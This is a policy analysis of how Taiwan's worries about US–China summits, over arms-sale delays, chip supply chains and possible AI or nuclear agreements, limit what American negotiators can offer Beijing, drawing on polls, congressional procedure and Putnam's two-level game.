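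In February 2026 Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, said he was "disappointed" in them. According to BusinessWorld, the KMT replied that he was poorly informed and asked whether the US Congress would ever pass "a blank-cheque budget for eight years". That was a fair question for a legislature to ask, though the delay was awkward for Taiwan's friends in Washington.

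On 8 May parliament passed a $25 billion version. Brookings' *How partisan is Taiwan's security debate?*, which reports an April survey of Taiwanese voters, notes that the bill lacks many of the key components Lai wanted. Drones were among the items that parliament cut, as Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan to draft new drone budget after defense bill cuts*, reported. The government then recovered some of the money:

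- In August parliament passed the regular 2026 budget, a record 266 days late, with NT$63.4 billion for drones and related items (Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes 2026 budget after record delay, drone budget intact* (2026)).
- Two weeks later it passed a separate drone bill, with a spending cap of NT$240 billion, or about $7.6 billion (Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap* (2026)).
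- In September the cabinet asked for another NT$607.6 billion, partly for drones and air defence. The request included NT$145.7 billion that the opposition had already rejected (Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes US$19.12 billion supplementary budget* (2026)).

The spending has so far done little to win Trump over. He called the arms package a negotiating chip a week after parliament approved the $25 billion. The vote did remove one reasonable ground for delay, doubt about how Taiwan would pay. But the Taipei Times reported that Ma Chun-wei of Tamkang University, on returning from the United States in September, said American doubts about Taiwan's ability to defend itself were still helping to delay sales.

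The drone bill may benefit Taiwan beyond its effect on Washington because it gives priority to drones made in Taiwan. These don't need Trump's approval, so he can't withhold them to please Xi.

### Lin Chia-lung's chip argument

Taiwan's best argument against being traded away is that America needs what Taiwan makes. The foreign minister made this case in June 2026 in *Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race* (Lin, 2026). The article borrows a comparison from Jensen Huang, then the head of the chip designer Nvidia, who describes AI as a cake that collapses if any of its five layers is missing: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. American companies lead in designing chips and running data centres, but they depend on Taiwanese companies to manufacture the chips, package them and build them into servers. Lin concluded that export controls and good software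 would not keep America ahead of China without a secure supply of hardware.

Lin wrote that Taiwan produces "over 90%" of advanced chips and "roughly 90%" of the world's AI servers. The chip figure is about right. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) says that factories in Taiwan make about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating in AI systems. Lin gives no source for the server figure, which probably describes the share made by Taiwanese companies, some of which also assemble servers in Mexico and the United States.

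If Lin is right, a president who let Beijing take Taiwan would risk the hardware that America's AI industry runs on. Walters made a similar point in September, saying Taiwan's chips and servers were worth more to the American economy than any amount of soybeans or jets Trump could sell to China.

The argument protects Taiwan much better against a large bargain than against a small one. If Trump says the US "opposes" Taiwanese independence, or holds back a radar for another six months, TSMC will still ship chips to Nvidia. These small concessions are also the easiest for Trump to make.

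Lin's article is about the AI race and does not mention US–China talks on AI safety. If the two governments agreed to slow AI development, American companies might need fewer of Taiwan's newest chips, and this protection would weaken somewhat. Neither government is close to such an agreement.

China has some power over the same supply chain. Taiwan's chip industry uses gallium and germanium, which come almost entirely from Chinese companies. The Stimson Center notes that Chinese exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024.

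### Moving the factories to America

Many Taiwanese call the chip industry a "silicon shield". Sacks explains two versions of the idea in *Trump's Trade Policy Feeds Taiwan's Growing U.S. Skepticism*, a 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. The first is that China will not attack because its manufacturers need Taiwanese chips. The second is that foreign governments will help defend the island because losing its chips would cause a global depression. Both versions depend on the factories being in Taiwan.

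The Trump administration wants to move some of Taiwan's chip production to the United States, so that American factories meet 40 per cent of US demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, according to the Stimson Center. Under a trade agreement signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit. TSMC was already expanding in Arizona.

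TPP chairman Huang Kuo-chang has warned that this would "hollow out" Taiwan. Sacks describes a common fear that the United States will take the industry and then abandon the island. Trump made that fear more plausible in May 2026, when he said he would like all of Taiwan's chipmakers to move to America.

The move will be slow, however. One of TSMC's six planned factories in Arizona was operating by the spring of 2026. Sacks cites a forecast that the American share of the world's chipmaking capacity will rise only from about 10 to 14 per cent by 2032, although this includes older chips as well as the advanced ones used for AI. The Stimson Center thinks that joint investment could even strengthen the shield by tying American companies more closely to their Taiwanese suppliers. That seems right for the next few years, when Arizona's output will be small and demand for AI chips high. But Beijing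 can wait until the 2030s, for which the argument is less convincing.

Taiwan also has little choice about investing. If it refused, Trump could raise tariffs on its exports, and he would have another reason to say that it gives America nothing in return for protection. Sacks would prefer American officials to say that America's interest in Taiwan predates semiconductors and does not depend on them. Taipei has been unable to get Trump to say this.

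### Pax Silica

In late January 2026, American and Taiwanese officials met for the Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue, a forum that dates from Trump's first term. They discussed AI, drones and other technology, and signed statements on economic security and on Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains for AI and chips. The State Department called Taiwan a "vital partner", BusinessWorld reported.

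Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, endorsed Pax Silica without becoming a member. By April the declaration had 14 signatories, including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Qatar. The Stimson Center reports that American officials have hinted that Taiwan may sign later. Lin's article refers to a "Silicon Age Declaration" signed at the January talks, apparently meaning the joint statement. That description makes Taiwan's position sound more formal than it is.

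Pax Silica appeals to Taipei because American officials who plan for AI now have to plan with Taiwan. A Commerce or State Department official who has spent a year building a supply chain that includes Taiwan will probably object to conceding anything on Taiwan to please Beijing. But Pax Silica concerns economic security and contains no promise to defend anyone. It also did not stop Trump from calling the arms package a negotiating chip less than four months later.

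### Disagreement within Taiwan

The governing DPP is publicly confident about the United States. After the January talks, Lai said Taiwan was on the right economic path and asked whether people wanted to keep working with America, Japan and Europe or "again lock ourselves into China". In September, The Atlantic published an article about whether Taiwan would give up. Joseph Wu, who heads the staff of Taiwan's National Security Council, replied that Taiwan's determination to defend itself had never been so firm, according to the Taiwanese news site ETtoday. Lai has offered to talk to Beijing as an equal, but China refuses.

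The KMT argues for dialogue with Beijing. On the day Lai praised the American talks, Hsiao Hsu-tsen, a deputy leader of the party, attended a forum in Beijing with China's Communist Party on AI, tourism and other supposedly non-political subjects. He said the two sides of the strait should cooperate "to earn money from the world" instead of quarrelling while foreign countries exploited Taiwan and hollowed it out. The KMT's chair, Cheng Li-wun, has also met Xi.

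If an American president may bargain over Taiwan, Taiwanese politicians can reasonably argue that they need their own direct contact with Beijing. Tension in the strait also gives Washington and Beijing more to bargain about. But Beijing chooses whom it talks to, and it can use friendly meetings with the opposition to suggest that Taiwan's elected government is the obstacle and to strengthen its message that America is unreliable.

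In the Brookings survey, only about 26 per cent of KMT supporters viewed China positively, and even fewer, about 15 per cent, viewed the United States positively.

Other writers want Taiwan to bargain harder with Washington. In an opinion article in the Taipei Times in the week of the Beijing summit, Liao Ming-hui of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research wrote that Taiwan was "certainly not Trump's bargaining chip". Liao would accept some factories abroad but keep research, production management and engineer training in Taiwan. Liao also wants Taiwan to ask for clear security commitments, faster arms deliveries and tariff relief in return for investment and purchases of American energy. Liao's complaint has some force, because Taiwan had already promised very large investments in the January trade agreement, and four months later Trump was still holding back the arms package.

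These writers and politicians mostly discuss AI as an industry or a race. Tang Shao-cheng, writing in Taiwan's United Daily News on 2 October 2026, supported US–China cooperation on AI. In the English translation, Watching America's *US-China AI Co-opetition and Taiwan's Role* (2026), he argues that deepfakes, fraud and loss of control over automated systems can harm people across borders, so Washington and Beijing have reason to communicate about incidents, assess risks and prevent misuse, even while they guard their core technology. His suggestions resemble the notification mechanism that Scott Bessent had proposed in New York 12 days earlier.

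Tang thinks Taiwan would do well if the US and China remained long-term rivals but cooperated in limited ways, as a reliable supplier with an interest in peace across the strait. He does not ask whether Beijing might demand concessions on Taiwan in return for cooperating. But he is right that an agreement to report AI accidents need not harm Taiwan, and Taiwanese people would be as exposed as anyone else to a serious accident.

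### Polls on American reliability

Pollsters in Taiwan have found quite different levels of confidence in the United States, partly because they ask different questions. The most optimistic figures come from the government-funded Institute for National Defense and Security Research. Its polls over the past five years, including one in October 2024 reported by Taiwan News, have found that about half the public expects American troops to help if China invades. More pessimistic results include a January 2026 survey by the Taiwan Inspiration Association, described in the Taipei Times, and an April survey by the Democracy Foundation in Taipei, reported in The Star's *Trump effect?* (2026). Academia Sinica asks about American credibility rather than whether the United States would send troops, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nearly 60% would 'resist' Chinese invasion without U.S. help*.

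| Pollster | Date and sample | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INDSR | October 2024 | Would the US send troops if China attacked? | 52.6% yes |
| Taiwan Inspiration Association | January 2026 | Would the US deploy forces if China invaded? | 56.4% no |
| Academia Sinica | 20–26 January 2026; 1,206 adults | Is the US a credible country? | About 34% yes |
| Brookings | 16–22 April 2026; 1,195 voters | Is the US a trustworthy ally? | 24% yes |
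| Brookings | Same survey | Would the US come to Taiwan's aid if China attacked? | About 35% likely, 40% unlikely, 26% neutral |
| Democracy Foundation | April 2026 | Would the US send troops if war broke out? | 57% no, under 25% yes |

Some of the gap comes from the answer options. Brookings offered a neutral option, which about a quarter of people chose. People can also expect American help without trusting America, for example because they think Washington would fight for Taiwan's chips. The INDSR and Democracy Foundation results are harder to reconcile, since both organizations asked about troops. Opinion may have worsened between October 2024 and April 2026, but the INDSR's results have been fairly steady.

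Much of the variation in opinion follows party lines. Brookings found that 67 per cent of DPP supporters thought American help was likely, while 63 per cent of KMT supporters and 59 per cent of TPP supporters were sceptical. Even among DPP supporters, only 45 per cent called the United States a trustworthy ally.

### Whether the 2026 summits moved opinion

The INDSR polled people in March 2026 and again from 28 to 31 May, two weeks after the Beijing summit. In March, 7.7 per cent thought US–China relations had improved over the previous six months and 38.2 per cent thought they had worsened. In May, 20.2 per cent saw an improvement and 7.7 per cent a decline, according to Su's *Public sees no easing in pressure from China* (2026).

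Few people thought this would help Taiwan. About half expected Chinese military pressure to stay the same after the summit, 28.4 per cent expected it to increase, and 5.9 per cent expected it to ease. The pollsters concluded that the public thought China's pressure on Taiwan had its own logic, which a meeting between presidents would not change.

These questions do not measure trust in the United States. *More in Taiwan favour goodwill to Beijing over defence ties with US* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the same May poll asked 1,127 people for the most important way to keep Taiwan safe. About 45 per cent chose stronger self-defence, 29.7 per cent chose goodwill towards China, and 11.8 per cent chose deeper cooperation with the United States. The last figure may understate support for cooperation, because people could choose only one answer and many who chose self-defence presumably want American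 weapons. In Academia Sinica's January survey, 69.5 per cent supported buying American weapons.

Trust seems to have fallen mainly before the summits. Academia Sinica's trust figure for January 2026 is well below its 2021 figure, but about the same as the one from around the time of Woodside, before Trump returned to office. Brookings found that trust fell between July 2024 and March 2025, then recovered slightly among everyone except DPP supporters. Sacks blames the decline on tariffs, pressure to move chip factories, and a sense that American policy is fickle. He cites a poll in which 81.9 per cent called Trump's tariffs on Taiwan unreasonable.

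Consistent with this, ABC News reported in mid-November, just before the Shenzhen summit, that attitudes had held steady. So the first two summits of 2026 probably changed how people saw US–China relations but had little effect on how much they trusted America, perhaps because those who distrusted Trump already expected remarks like the ones he made in May.

### The cost of complaining in public

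Taiwanese officials have to decide how loudly to voice their fears. When deputy foreign minister François Wu said in April that he feared finding Taiwan "on the menu", he warned Washington that a concession would be noticed. But he also gave Beijing a quotation it could use. Chinese propaganda tells Taiwanese people that America will abandon them, and they are more likely to believe it if one of their own ministers appears to agree.

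Scepticism about the US could then become self-fulfilling. Sacks worries that Taiwanese who lose faith in America may decide to negotiate with Beijing while Taiwan still has some leverage, and that Beijing might increase its pressure if it believed Washington would not respond. Brookings cites research showing that pro-China media can sway independent voters, who follow politics less closely and can decide elections.

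So far, doubt about America is more common in Taiwan than defeatism. In Academia Sinica's January survey, 58.7 per cent said they would resist an invasion even if the United States stayed out, and 56.5 per cent if it intervened, a difference within the margin of error. In INDSR surveys since 2021, around 70 per cent have said they would be willing to defend Taiwan. Poll answers are only a rough guide to what people would do in a war, and Stanford APARC's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security*, a summary based on the Academia Sinica survey project, calls their willingness to fight "highly conditional". But the results suggest that the government could be a little franker about American unreliability without causing panic.

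Not objecting publicly also has risks. If ministers repeat after every summit that American policy is unchanged, Trump faces no consequences for holding back the arms package, and an American official could reasonably conclude that Taipei can tolerate the delay. If nobody disputes a phrase, Beijing can also treat it as accepted.

Taipei usually compromises by praising American policy, attacking Beijing's account of it, and leaving most of the criticism of Trump to American senators and newspaper columnists. It makes an exception when the wording touches Taiwan's status, as it did over the September fact sheet's line about wartime allies. This approach has suited disputes about wording, where officials can object quickly and specifically. It has worked less well for the delayed arms package, because officials have no particular sentence to object to.

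## How Taiwan's fears limit what US negotiators can offer

Taiwan's government cannot veto an American offer to Beijing, but it can help make one politically risky. Its officials tell members of Congress, allied governments and reporters what they fear. Those people may then denounce a president who considers such an offer, and a negotiator who expects this may drop the concession or try to disguise it.

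### Putnam's two-level game

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a game that leaders play at two tables. A leader bargains with a foreign government at one table and, at the other, with the people at home whose support she needs, such as legislators, interest groups and her own officials. Putnam called the range of deals those people would accept a "win-set". Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only where their win-sets overlap.

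Suppose Washington wants China to report serious AI accidents. Beijing might agree in return for similar American reports, looser chip controls, or slower arms sales to Taiwan. If Congress rules out looser chip controls and slower arms sales, the two governments can still agree to exchange reports. But if Beijing insists on slower arms sales, there is no deal, even if both presidents want one.

A small win-set makes failure more likely, but Putnam noted that it can also help a negotiator. If she can truthfully say that her legislature would never accept a demand, the other side may settle for less. Biden could make this argument in 2023, when 22 Republican senators warned him against any change in Taiwan policy. Trump could have used Reagan's assurances the same way in May 2026, but he dismissed them as too old to bring up with Xi.

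Putnam's model is easiest to apply when a legislature has to vote. The US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, but most of what Trump could offer Xi needs no vote. His critics can only oppose such a deal afterwards, through hearings, budgets and elections, so a president willing to accept that opposition has a wide win-set. Taiwan takes part in neither the US–China talks nor the domestic American bargaining over them, so it tries to narrow the American win-set by giving the president's critics at home information and encouragement.

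### How worry in Taipei reaches Washington

In February 2026 the Taiwanese-American lobby group FAPA asked Congress to write the Six Assurances into law (FAPA 2026). Its president, Su-Mei Kao, said the United States "should never allow Beijing to influence decisions about Taiwan's defensive needs".

Three months later, six Democratic and two Republican senators wrote to Trump, a week before he met Xi in Beijing. In the US Senate's *Bipartisan Letter to President Trump on Taiwan* (2026), they urged him to send the stalled arms package to Congress and to make clear that American support for Taiwan was "not up for negotiation". Many of them had visited Taiwan in recent months. (They dated Congress's informal clearance of the package to January 2025, evidently a slip for 2026.)

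After the Beijing summit, two senators from each party proposed a resolution stating that the United States had not agreed to "prior consultation" with China on arms sales (Chalfant, 2026, *Senators pitch bipartisan affirmation of US-Taiwan ties amid arms sale pause*). Two of the four, Jeanne Shaheen and Thom Tillis, had appeared at a press conference in Taipei with Joseph Wu of Taiwan's National Security Council.

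It is hard to say how much of this Taipei caused. Visits and briefings let Taiwanese officials tell American lawmakers about their concerns and when to speak up. But the senators also had their own reasons, and in their May letter they mentioned jobs in the American arms industry and the damage a war would do to supply chains. Some of them would probably have objected to Trump's delay even without hearing from anyone in Taiwan.

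The administration's replies show how a president can keep a concession while denying that he made one. The acting Navy secretary had said the pause would save munitions for the Iran war. By the next day, a source familiar with the process had told Chalfant that the sales were unrelated to the war and that the military had more than enough munitions. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said only that the details were "predecisional" and that Taiwan policy remained unchanged. Because the replies differed, critics who suspected a favour to Xi had no single explanation to disprove.

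A change of wording is harder to hide than a delay. If Trump told reporters that the United States "opposes" Taiwan independence, the change would be public immediately. Pressure from Taiwan's supporters therefore probably works better against new wording than against a delay, and it may push a president who wants to please Beijing towards delay.

### What Congress can stop, and what it cannot start

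Congress has considerable power to stop an arms sale. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) sets out the procedure for a large sale to a buyer such as Taiwan:

1. The State Department informally tells the House and Senate foreign affairs committees about the sale, usually 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. If a member objects by placing a "hold", the department generally waits, although the law lets it go ahead.
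2. The president formally notifies Congress and then waits 30 days before the government offers a contract. This applies to major equipment worth at least $14 million, and to other defence articles and services worth at least $50 million.
3. During those 30 days Congress can pass a joint resolution against the sale, which the president can veto.

Congress has never blocked a sale with such a resolution. In 2019 both chambers passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. Lawmakers have, however, changed the timing or contents of some sales by objecting early.

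The stalled package has passed the first step and is waiting for the second. Members of Congress can use this procedure to slow a sale but not to speed one up. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president doesn't have to submit a proposal until he decides he is ready to proceed. The eight senators asked Trump in their letter to notify Congress of the package "as required by law", but the Arms Export Control Act only requires him to notify Congress before he sells weapons, not to make the sale.

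The president, by contrast, can choose to move faster. In March 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared emergencies to skip the waiting period for sales to Israel and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati sales included a long-range radar, air-to-air missiles and a counter-drone system. Taiwan was also waiting for a radar and counter-drone equipment. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Gulf was close to a war and Taiwan was not, but it suggests that something other than procedure held back the Taiwanese package.

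#### Money

Congress can also pay for weapons. On 15 July the House passed a spending bill with $500 million in military financing for Taiwan, according to Defense News' *US Congress approves money for Taiwan defense* (2026). Huang Chung-ting, of the Institute for National Defense and Security Research in Taipei, said the bill showed that Congress had not reduced its support after the Trump–Xi meeting. Sean King, of the consultancy Park Strategies, pointed out that such financing determines how Taiwan pays for weapons but doesn't affect whether Washington sells them.

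Other US security funding for Taiwan may be harder for a summit to disrupt. The defence law for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, authorised $1 billion for the Taiwan Security Cooperation Initiative. This was more than triple the previous year's amount, according to FAPA's *NDAA Strengthens U.S.–Taiwan Security Ties; Taiwan Non-Discrimination Act Enacted* (2025). In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee voted 44–12 for a bill with up to $1 billion more, covering medical support, training and joint work on uncrewed systems (Taipei Times' *US House approves Taiwan defense bill* (2026)). Some of that work can presumably go ahead while an arms sale is on hold, though the administration still has to carry it out.

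Congress could in principle go further and withhold money for something Trump wants until he submits the package. But he could veto that bill, and lawmakers would have to risk a budget fight over a weapons order that few voters have heard of.

#### Hearings and reports

Congress can use hearings to make officials explain themselves in public. In June, Michael DeSombre told a House committee that the Assurances still stood, and Taiwan's supporters can now quote him. In January 2027 Democrats will take over the committees and their power to issue subpoenas. They could ask for the internal record of why the package stalled, although a president can resist handing over his staff's advice. A witness can also repeat, as Parnell did, that the president has not decided.

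Reporting laws require an administration to put information in writing. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee unveiled a defence bill that would require a review of how slow arms sales to Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Philippines affect the Pentagon's defence plans. Taiwan News reports that the bill would also authorise a stockpile programme of reserve weapons for Taiwan. The review might identify factory backlogs and slow paperwork, but it could easily miss a delay that exists only because the president hasn't signed anything.

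The proposed Six Assurances Act would address that problem more directly by requiring a president to give notice before pausing arms sales or negotiating over them with Beijing. Senator Jeff Merkley, one of its sponsors, said it would stop any administration from backing away "behind closed doors", the Taipei Times reported. The notice would give lawmakers a date and a stated reason to argue about, but they still could not make the president approve a sale.

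### Japan and other allies

Allied governments can also make a concession harder for US negotiators to offer, because the United States needs their bases and cooperation. Japan was the most worried ally in 2026. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had angered Beijing the year before by saying that a conflict over Taiwan could draw Japan in.

Before the September summit, Takaichi tried to speak to Trump, and a senior Japanese diplomat went to Washington to help arrange the conversation, according to AsiaOne's *US allies fret over how Trump might play his Taiwan hand* (2026). Tokyo wanted Trump to keep to established wording on Taiwan and make the issue less central than it had been in May. Two senior lawmakers from Japan's ruling party said they most feared that he would soften his position on Taiwan in return for Chinese purchases of American goods, which he could present to voters before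 the midterm elections. They did not mention AI or nuclear talks.

Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, told reporters that his government had been conveying its positions to the United States before the summit. Japan was doing the same, so Trump's officials would have heard much the same request from a treaty ally and from a government they don't recognise.

Japan's public statements were much milder. Its foreign ministry said it would "closely follow with great interest" the meeting. The franker comments came from people who asked AsiaOne not to name them, and a president can easily ignore anonymous worries. Tokyo had good reasons to be cautious, since it depends on American protection and has its own trade disputes.

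Chatham House described a more serious risk, that US allies who come to believe Washington is managing them and would not defend them may take stronger measures for their own security, including acquiring nuclear weapons. Japan and South Korea are already increasing their defence spending. Neither has decided to build nuclear weapons, and a single concession on Taiwan would be unlikely to change that. Still, a nuclear agreement with China would be a bad deal if the concessions Washington made to get it led Japan to conclude that it needed its own nuclear weapons.

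Not all of Taiwan's neighbours want a firmer American line. During a visit to Washington that September, Malaysia's director general of national security said the United States and other Western countries greatly underestimated how much Taiwan matters to Beijing. His warning is more an argument for caution than for a large arms sale just before a summit, though he did not ask Washington to concede anything.

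### Ten possible offers

An American negotiator seeking an agreement on AI or nuclear risk could offer Beijing many things, only some of which would hurt Taiwan. The table lists ten, starting with the least harmful.

| Possible US offer | Cost to Taiwan | Does it touch an Assurance? | Who could stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchanges between AI experts | Almost none | No | Congress, by refusing money |
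| Notification of AI incidents | Almost none, and some possible benefit | No | Congress, by refusing money |
| Another human-control statement on nuclear weapons | None, if it repeats the Lima wording | No | Nobody in practice |
| Looser chip controls | Indirect, but large if the chips help China's military | No | Congress, by passing a law |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Potentially large, depending on the definition | No | The Senate, if it is a treaty; otherwise Congress, through military budgets |
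| A no-first-use pledge | Disputed; it might make an invasion look less risky | No | The Senate, if it is a treaty; nobody, if it is only a declaration |
| Delaying arms sales | Direct, and greater the longer it lasts | Not literally, because a delay sets no end date | Nobody reliably |
| Consulting Beijing on arms sales | Beijing gains influence over what Taiwan can buy | Yes on the broad reading; on the narrow one, only if Washington agrees to consult | Nobody beforehand |
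| Saying "opposes" | Ends US neutrality on the outcome | Arguably, the one on sovereignty | Nobody beforehand |
| Pressing Taipei to negotiate | Taiwan loses its free choice of when to talk and on what terms | Yes, the firmest of the six | Taipei, by refusing |

The Assurances give little help in sorting these offers, because only consultation and pressure to negotiate fall fairly clearly under them. A president can also make several of the most harmful offers alone. A treaty on autonomous weapons would need months of negotiation and 67 votes in the Senate, but a president can simply say that the US "opposes" Taiwanese independence, and the aides who prepare him for the meeting are the last people able to stop him.

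An offer to press Taipei to negotiate is the only one Taiwan could block itself, because Trump cannot make President Lai Ching-te negotiate with Xi. Lai has already offered to talk as an equal, so American pressure would in practice mean pushing him to accept Beijing's conditions. Trump could withhold weapons until Lai agreed.

Beijing might also ask for concessions that the table leaves out. Chatham House suggested that these could include limits on visits by American cabinet members to Taiwan, or on stopovers in the United States by Taiwan's president. Neither limit would break an Assurance, but both would reduce Taipei's contact with the people it relies on to warn it about the next concession.

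#### Chip controls

Looser chip controls would be the most natural American offer in AI talks held alongside trade talks. The harm to Taiwan depends on which chips China gets and who uses them. The same chip can run a shopping assistant or help analyse satellite pictures of Taiwanese airfields.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, Sherry Hsiao writes that Beijing's wish for unification is independent of any economic gain. If she is right, selling China more Taiwanese-made chips might do little to make Taiwan safer, even if it gave Beijing more to lose in a war. She adds that Chinese regulators are considering a proposal to bar firms such as Huawei and Alibaba from having their advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. If they adopt it, Beijing may value American chip concessions less than it once did.

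Hsiao argues that competition over AI and the security of Taiwan are becoming harder for the United States to separate. Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 partners in Taiwan's supply chain. Even if American officials kept any mention of Taiwan out of an AI agreement, any limit on the supply of computing power would directly affect Taiwanese companies.

Washington has recently been moving away from this concession. A rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). But in the same article, Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group counted an "easing of the technology embargo" among Beijing's strategic gains.

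### Autonomous weapons and Taiwan's drones

A US–China agreement limiting autonomous weapons could weaken Taiwan's defences even if it didn't mention Taiwan. Taiwan is buying and building drones because they are much cheaper than the ships and aircraft they can threaten. In an invasion, China would try to jam the radio links between these drones and their operators. Once its link fails, a drone can attack a landing ship only if its onboard software can recognise the ship and strike without a person's approval. Autonomy would also let a few operators control many drones.

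If the United States promised Beijing that a person would approve every strike, it could hardly help Taiwan build drones that strike without that approval. The US defence law for fiscal year 2026 already requires a joint programme with Taiwan to develop and produce uncrewed systems, FAPA reports. American promises would not legally apply to drones that Taiwan makes itself, but they might limit the American software and parts that go into them.

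How much a limit on autonomous weapons would hurt Taiwan depends heavily on how its terms are defined. Taiwan could probably accept a ban that used Beijing's narrow definition, which covers only weapons that nobody can switch off, because few armed forces want those. A rule requiring "meaningful human control" might be harmless or crippling. If an officer could satisfy it by approving a type of target and an area of sea before launch, Taiwan could still use its drones against an invasion fleet. If the officer had to approve each target as it appeared, jamming would defeat the drones by cutting their link to the officer.

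Limits would also bind China, which has a far larger drone industry, so Taiwan might even gain from a strict rule that both sides obeyed. But Taiwan would have reason to worry about a limit that nobody could verify. Inspectors can count drones more easily than they can check what the software will do, and an army could add a forbidden function with an update just before a war. American officials would also have to answer to Congress and the press if they broke the rule, while Chinese officials would face much less scrutiny at home. Accounts of the New York talks in September do not mention any proposal of this kind.

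### Does the constraint do more good than harm?

Supporters of the constraint can argue that it protects the United States as well as Taiwan. If Beijing learns that an American president will change the wording of US policy on Taiwan or delay an arms sale to get an agreement, it has a reason to demand the same concession every time. If it believes that Congress would make such concessions too politically difficult, it may bargain over something else. Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk report in the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* that China interprets the current delay as proof that it has a say in the timing of sales, if not a veto.

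The argument for giving US negotiators more room is that a serious accident with an advanced AI system could harm people in every country, including Taiwan. If such systems are improving quickly, losing a year of cooperation might do more damage than changing a word in the official US position on Taiwan. Taiwan is also the subject Beijing most wants to discuss, so a negotiator who can offer nothing on Taiwan or chips may achieve little beyond agreeing to meet again. And politicians who dislike any agreement with China can use Taiwan as a respectable reason to oppose one.

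These two positions differ mainly on whether a concession on Taiwan would make AI safer. There is little sign that Beijing would accept strict limits on dangerous AI only in return for an American statement opposing Taiwanese independence. China accepted the human-control statement in 2024 and began the 2026 AI dialogue without the US saying it "opposes" independence. If Beijing did insist on that trade, the choice would be painful, and some reasonable people would accept.

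Trump's delay of the arms package does not appear to have gained the US much either. In May 2026 China refused to approve a visit by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, until Trump decided on the sale, according to a Financial Times report cited in Semafor's *Debatable*. While the decision remained open, Beijing could use it to justify withholding military contact, which Washington wants in order to prevent accidents. Glaser and Munk add that the longer the delay lasts, the angrier Beijing will be when it ends.

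The two sides would also deliver at different speeds. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told AsiaOne that Beijing had learned not to keep its side of a promise all at once and would "do it step by step". An American president who said the US "opposes" Taiwanese independence would make the whole concession on the first day, then wait for China to reveal, over months or years, how it was controlling its AI systems.

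For now, the constraint seems to prevent very few agreements. That could change if Washington asked for something China strongly disliked, such as foreign inspections of Chinese data centres. US negotiators would then need to make a large offer in return, and it would be sensible to look first for one that doesn't involve Taiwan.

### How well the constraint worked in 2026

Taiwan's supporters failed to keep arms sales out of the summits. Before his trip to Beijing, Trump said publicly that he intended to discuss them with Xi, according to The Online Citizen's *US pauses Taiwan arms sale as Trump considers talks with Taiwan president* (2026). The senators' letter a week before the summit did not change his mind, and by mid-November he had not sent the arms package to Congress.

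Putnam's model can explain this without assuming that Congress was weak or indifferent. Trump needed no vote to talk to Xi or to leave a document unsent, so Congress's views barely limited what he could do. They might still have changed what he wanted if he had feared losing support. But in May his critics were mostly Democrats, and Tillis, the only Republican to back both the letter and the resolution, was not seeking re-election.

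Earlier presidents also delayed arms sales, often because they worried that supporting Taiwan would spoil cooperation with Beijing. The German Marshall Fund calls the current delay the fourth major disruption in 21 years, after those of 2005–2006, 2007–2008 and 2011–2015. Taiwan's supporters in Congress have therefore never been able to guarantee steady sales. Trump went further than his predecessors by telling a television interviewer that he was using the weapons to bargain.

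Taiwan fared better on wording. Trump came close to Beijing's position in May when he said, "I'm not looking to have somebody go independent." But when Xi pressed him in September to say that the US "opposes" Taiwan's independence, Glaser and Munk write that he "did not take the bait".

Fear of the reaction in Congress, Tokyo and Taipei may have helped keep Trump from changing the US wording on Taiwan. His officials had also said repeatedly that policy was unchanged, and new wording would have embarrassed them. But Trump may simply have seen no reason to give Xi a concession without getting anything in return, or he may be saving the change for a larger deal. It is hard to tell from outside whether critics restrained him or he is waiting for a better offer.

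### Ways to reassure Taipei

American officials could gain more freedom to negotiate on AI by lowering Taiwan's fears. If Taipei were confident that a new round of talks had nothing to do with weapons, it would have no reason to alert anyone.

The simplest step would be for American officials to brief Taiwan before each round of talks. Taiwanese officials would learn what was on the agenda and could object while the text could still change. This would be especially useful for autonomous weapons, where American diplomats might not notice that a definition excluded a drone Taiwan was planning to buy. American officials may worry about leaks, and they cannot describe a plan the president has not shared with anyone. So briefings would work better for the AI dialogue, where officials prepare the proposals, than for a private conversation between Trump and Xi.

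Washington could also state publicly that the AI talks include no terms on Taiwan. It would give up almost nothing by doing so, and members of Congress could quote the statement if the administration later changed course. Officials would have to repeat it at every round, because leaving it out once would cause alarm. Beijing might answer that Taiwan affects the whole relationship, but if it did so publicly, Taipei would at least know where it stood.

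A US assurance about Taiwan would have to cover delays as well as promises. "We made no commitments on Taiwan" would be true even if an official had quietly advised the president to hold an arms package until the next session of talks. A stronger statement would say that the timing of arms sales does not depend on progress in talks about AI or nuclear risk. Outsiders could check that statement against what the president did.

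He could make that statement believable by approving some weapons during the talks. Glaser and Munk recommend that the administration quickly resume notifications to Congress and prepare for a small first group of weapons. Beijing would object and might cancel a session of the AI dialogue. But a small sale would probably provoke it less than the whole $14 billion package, and waiting would make its eventual reaction worse.

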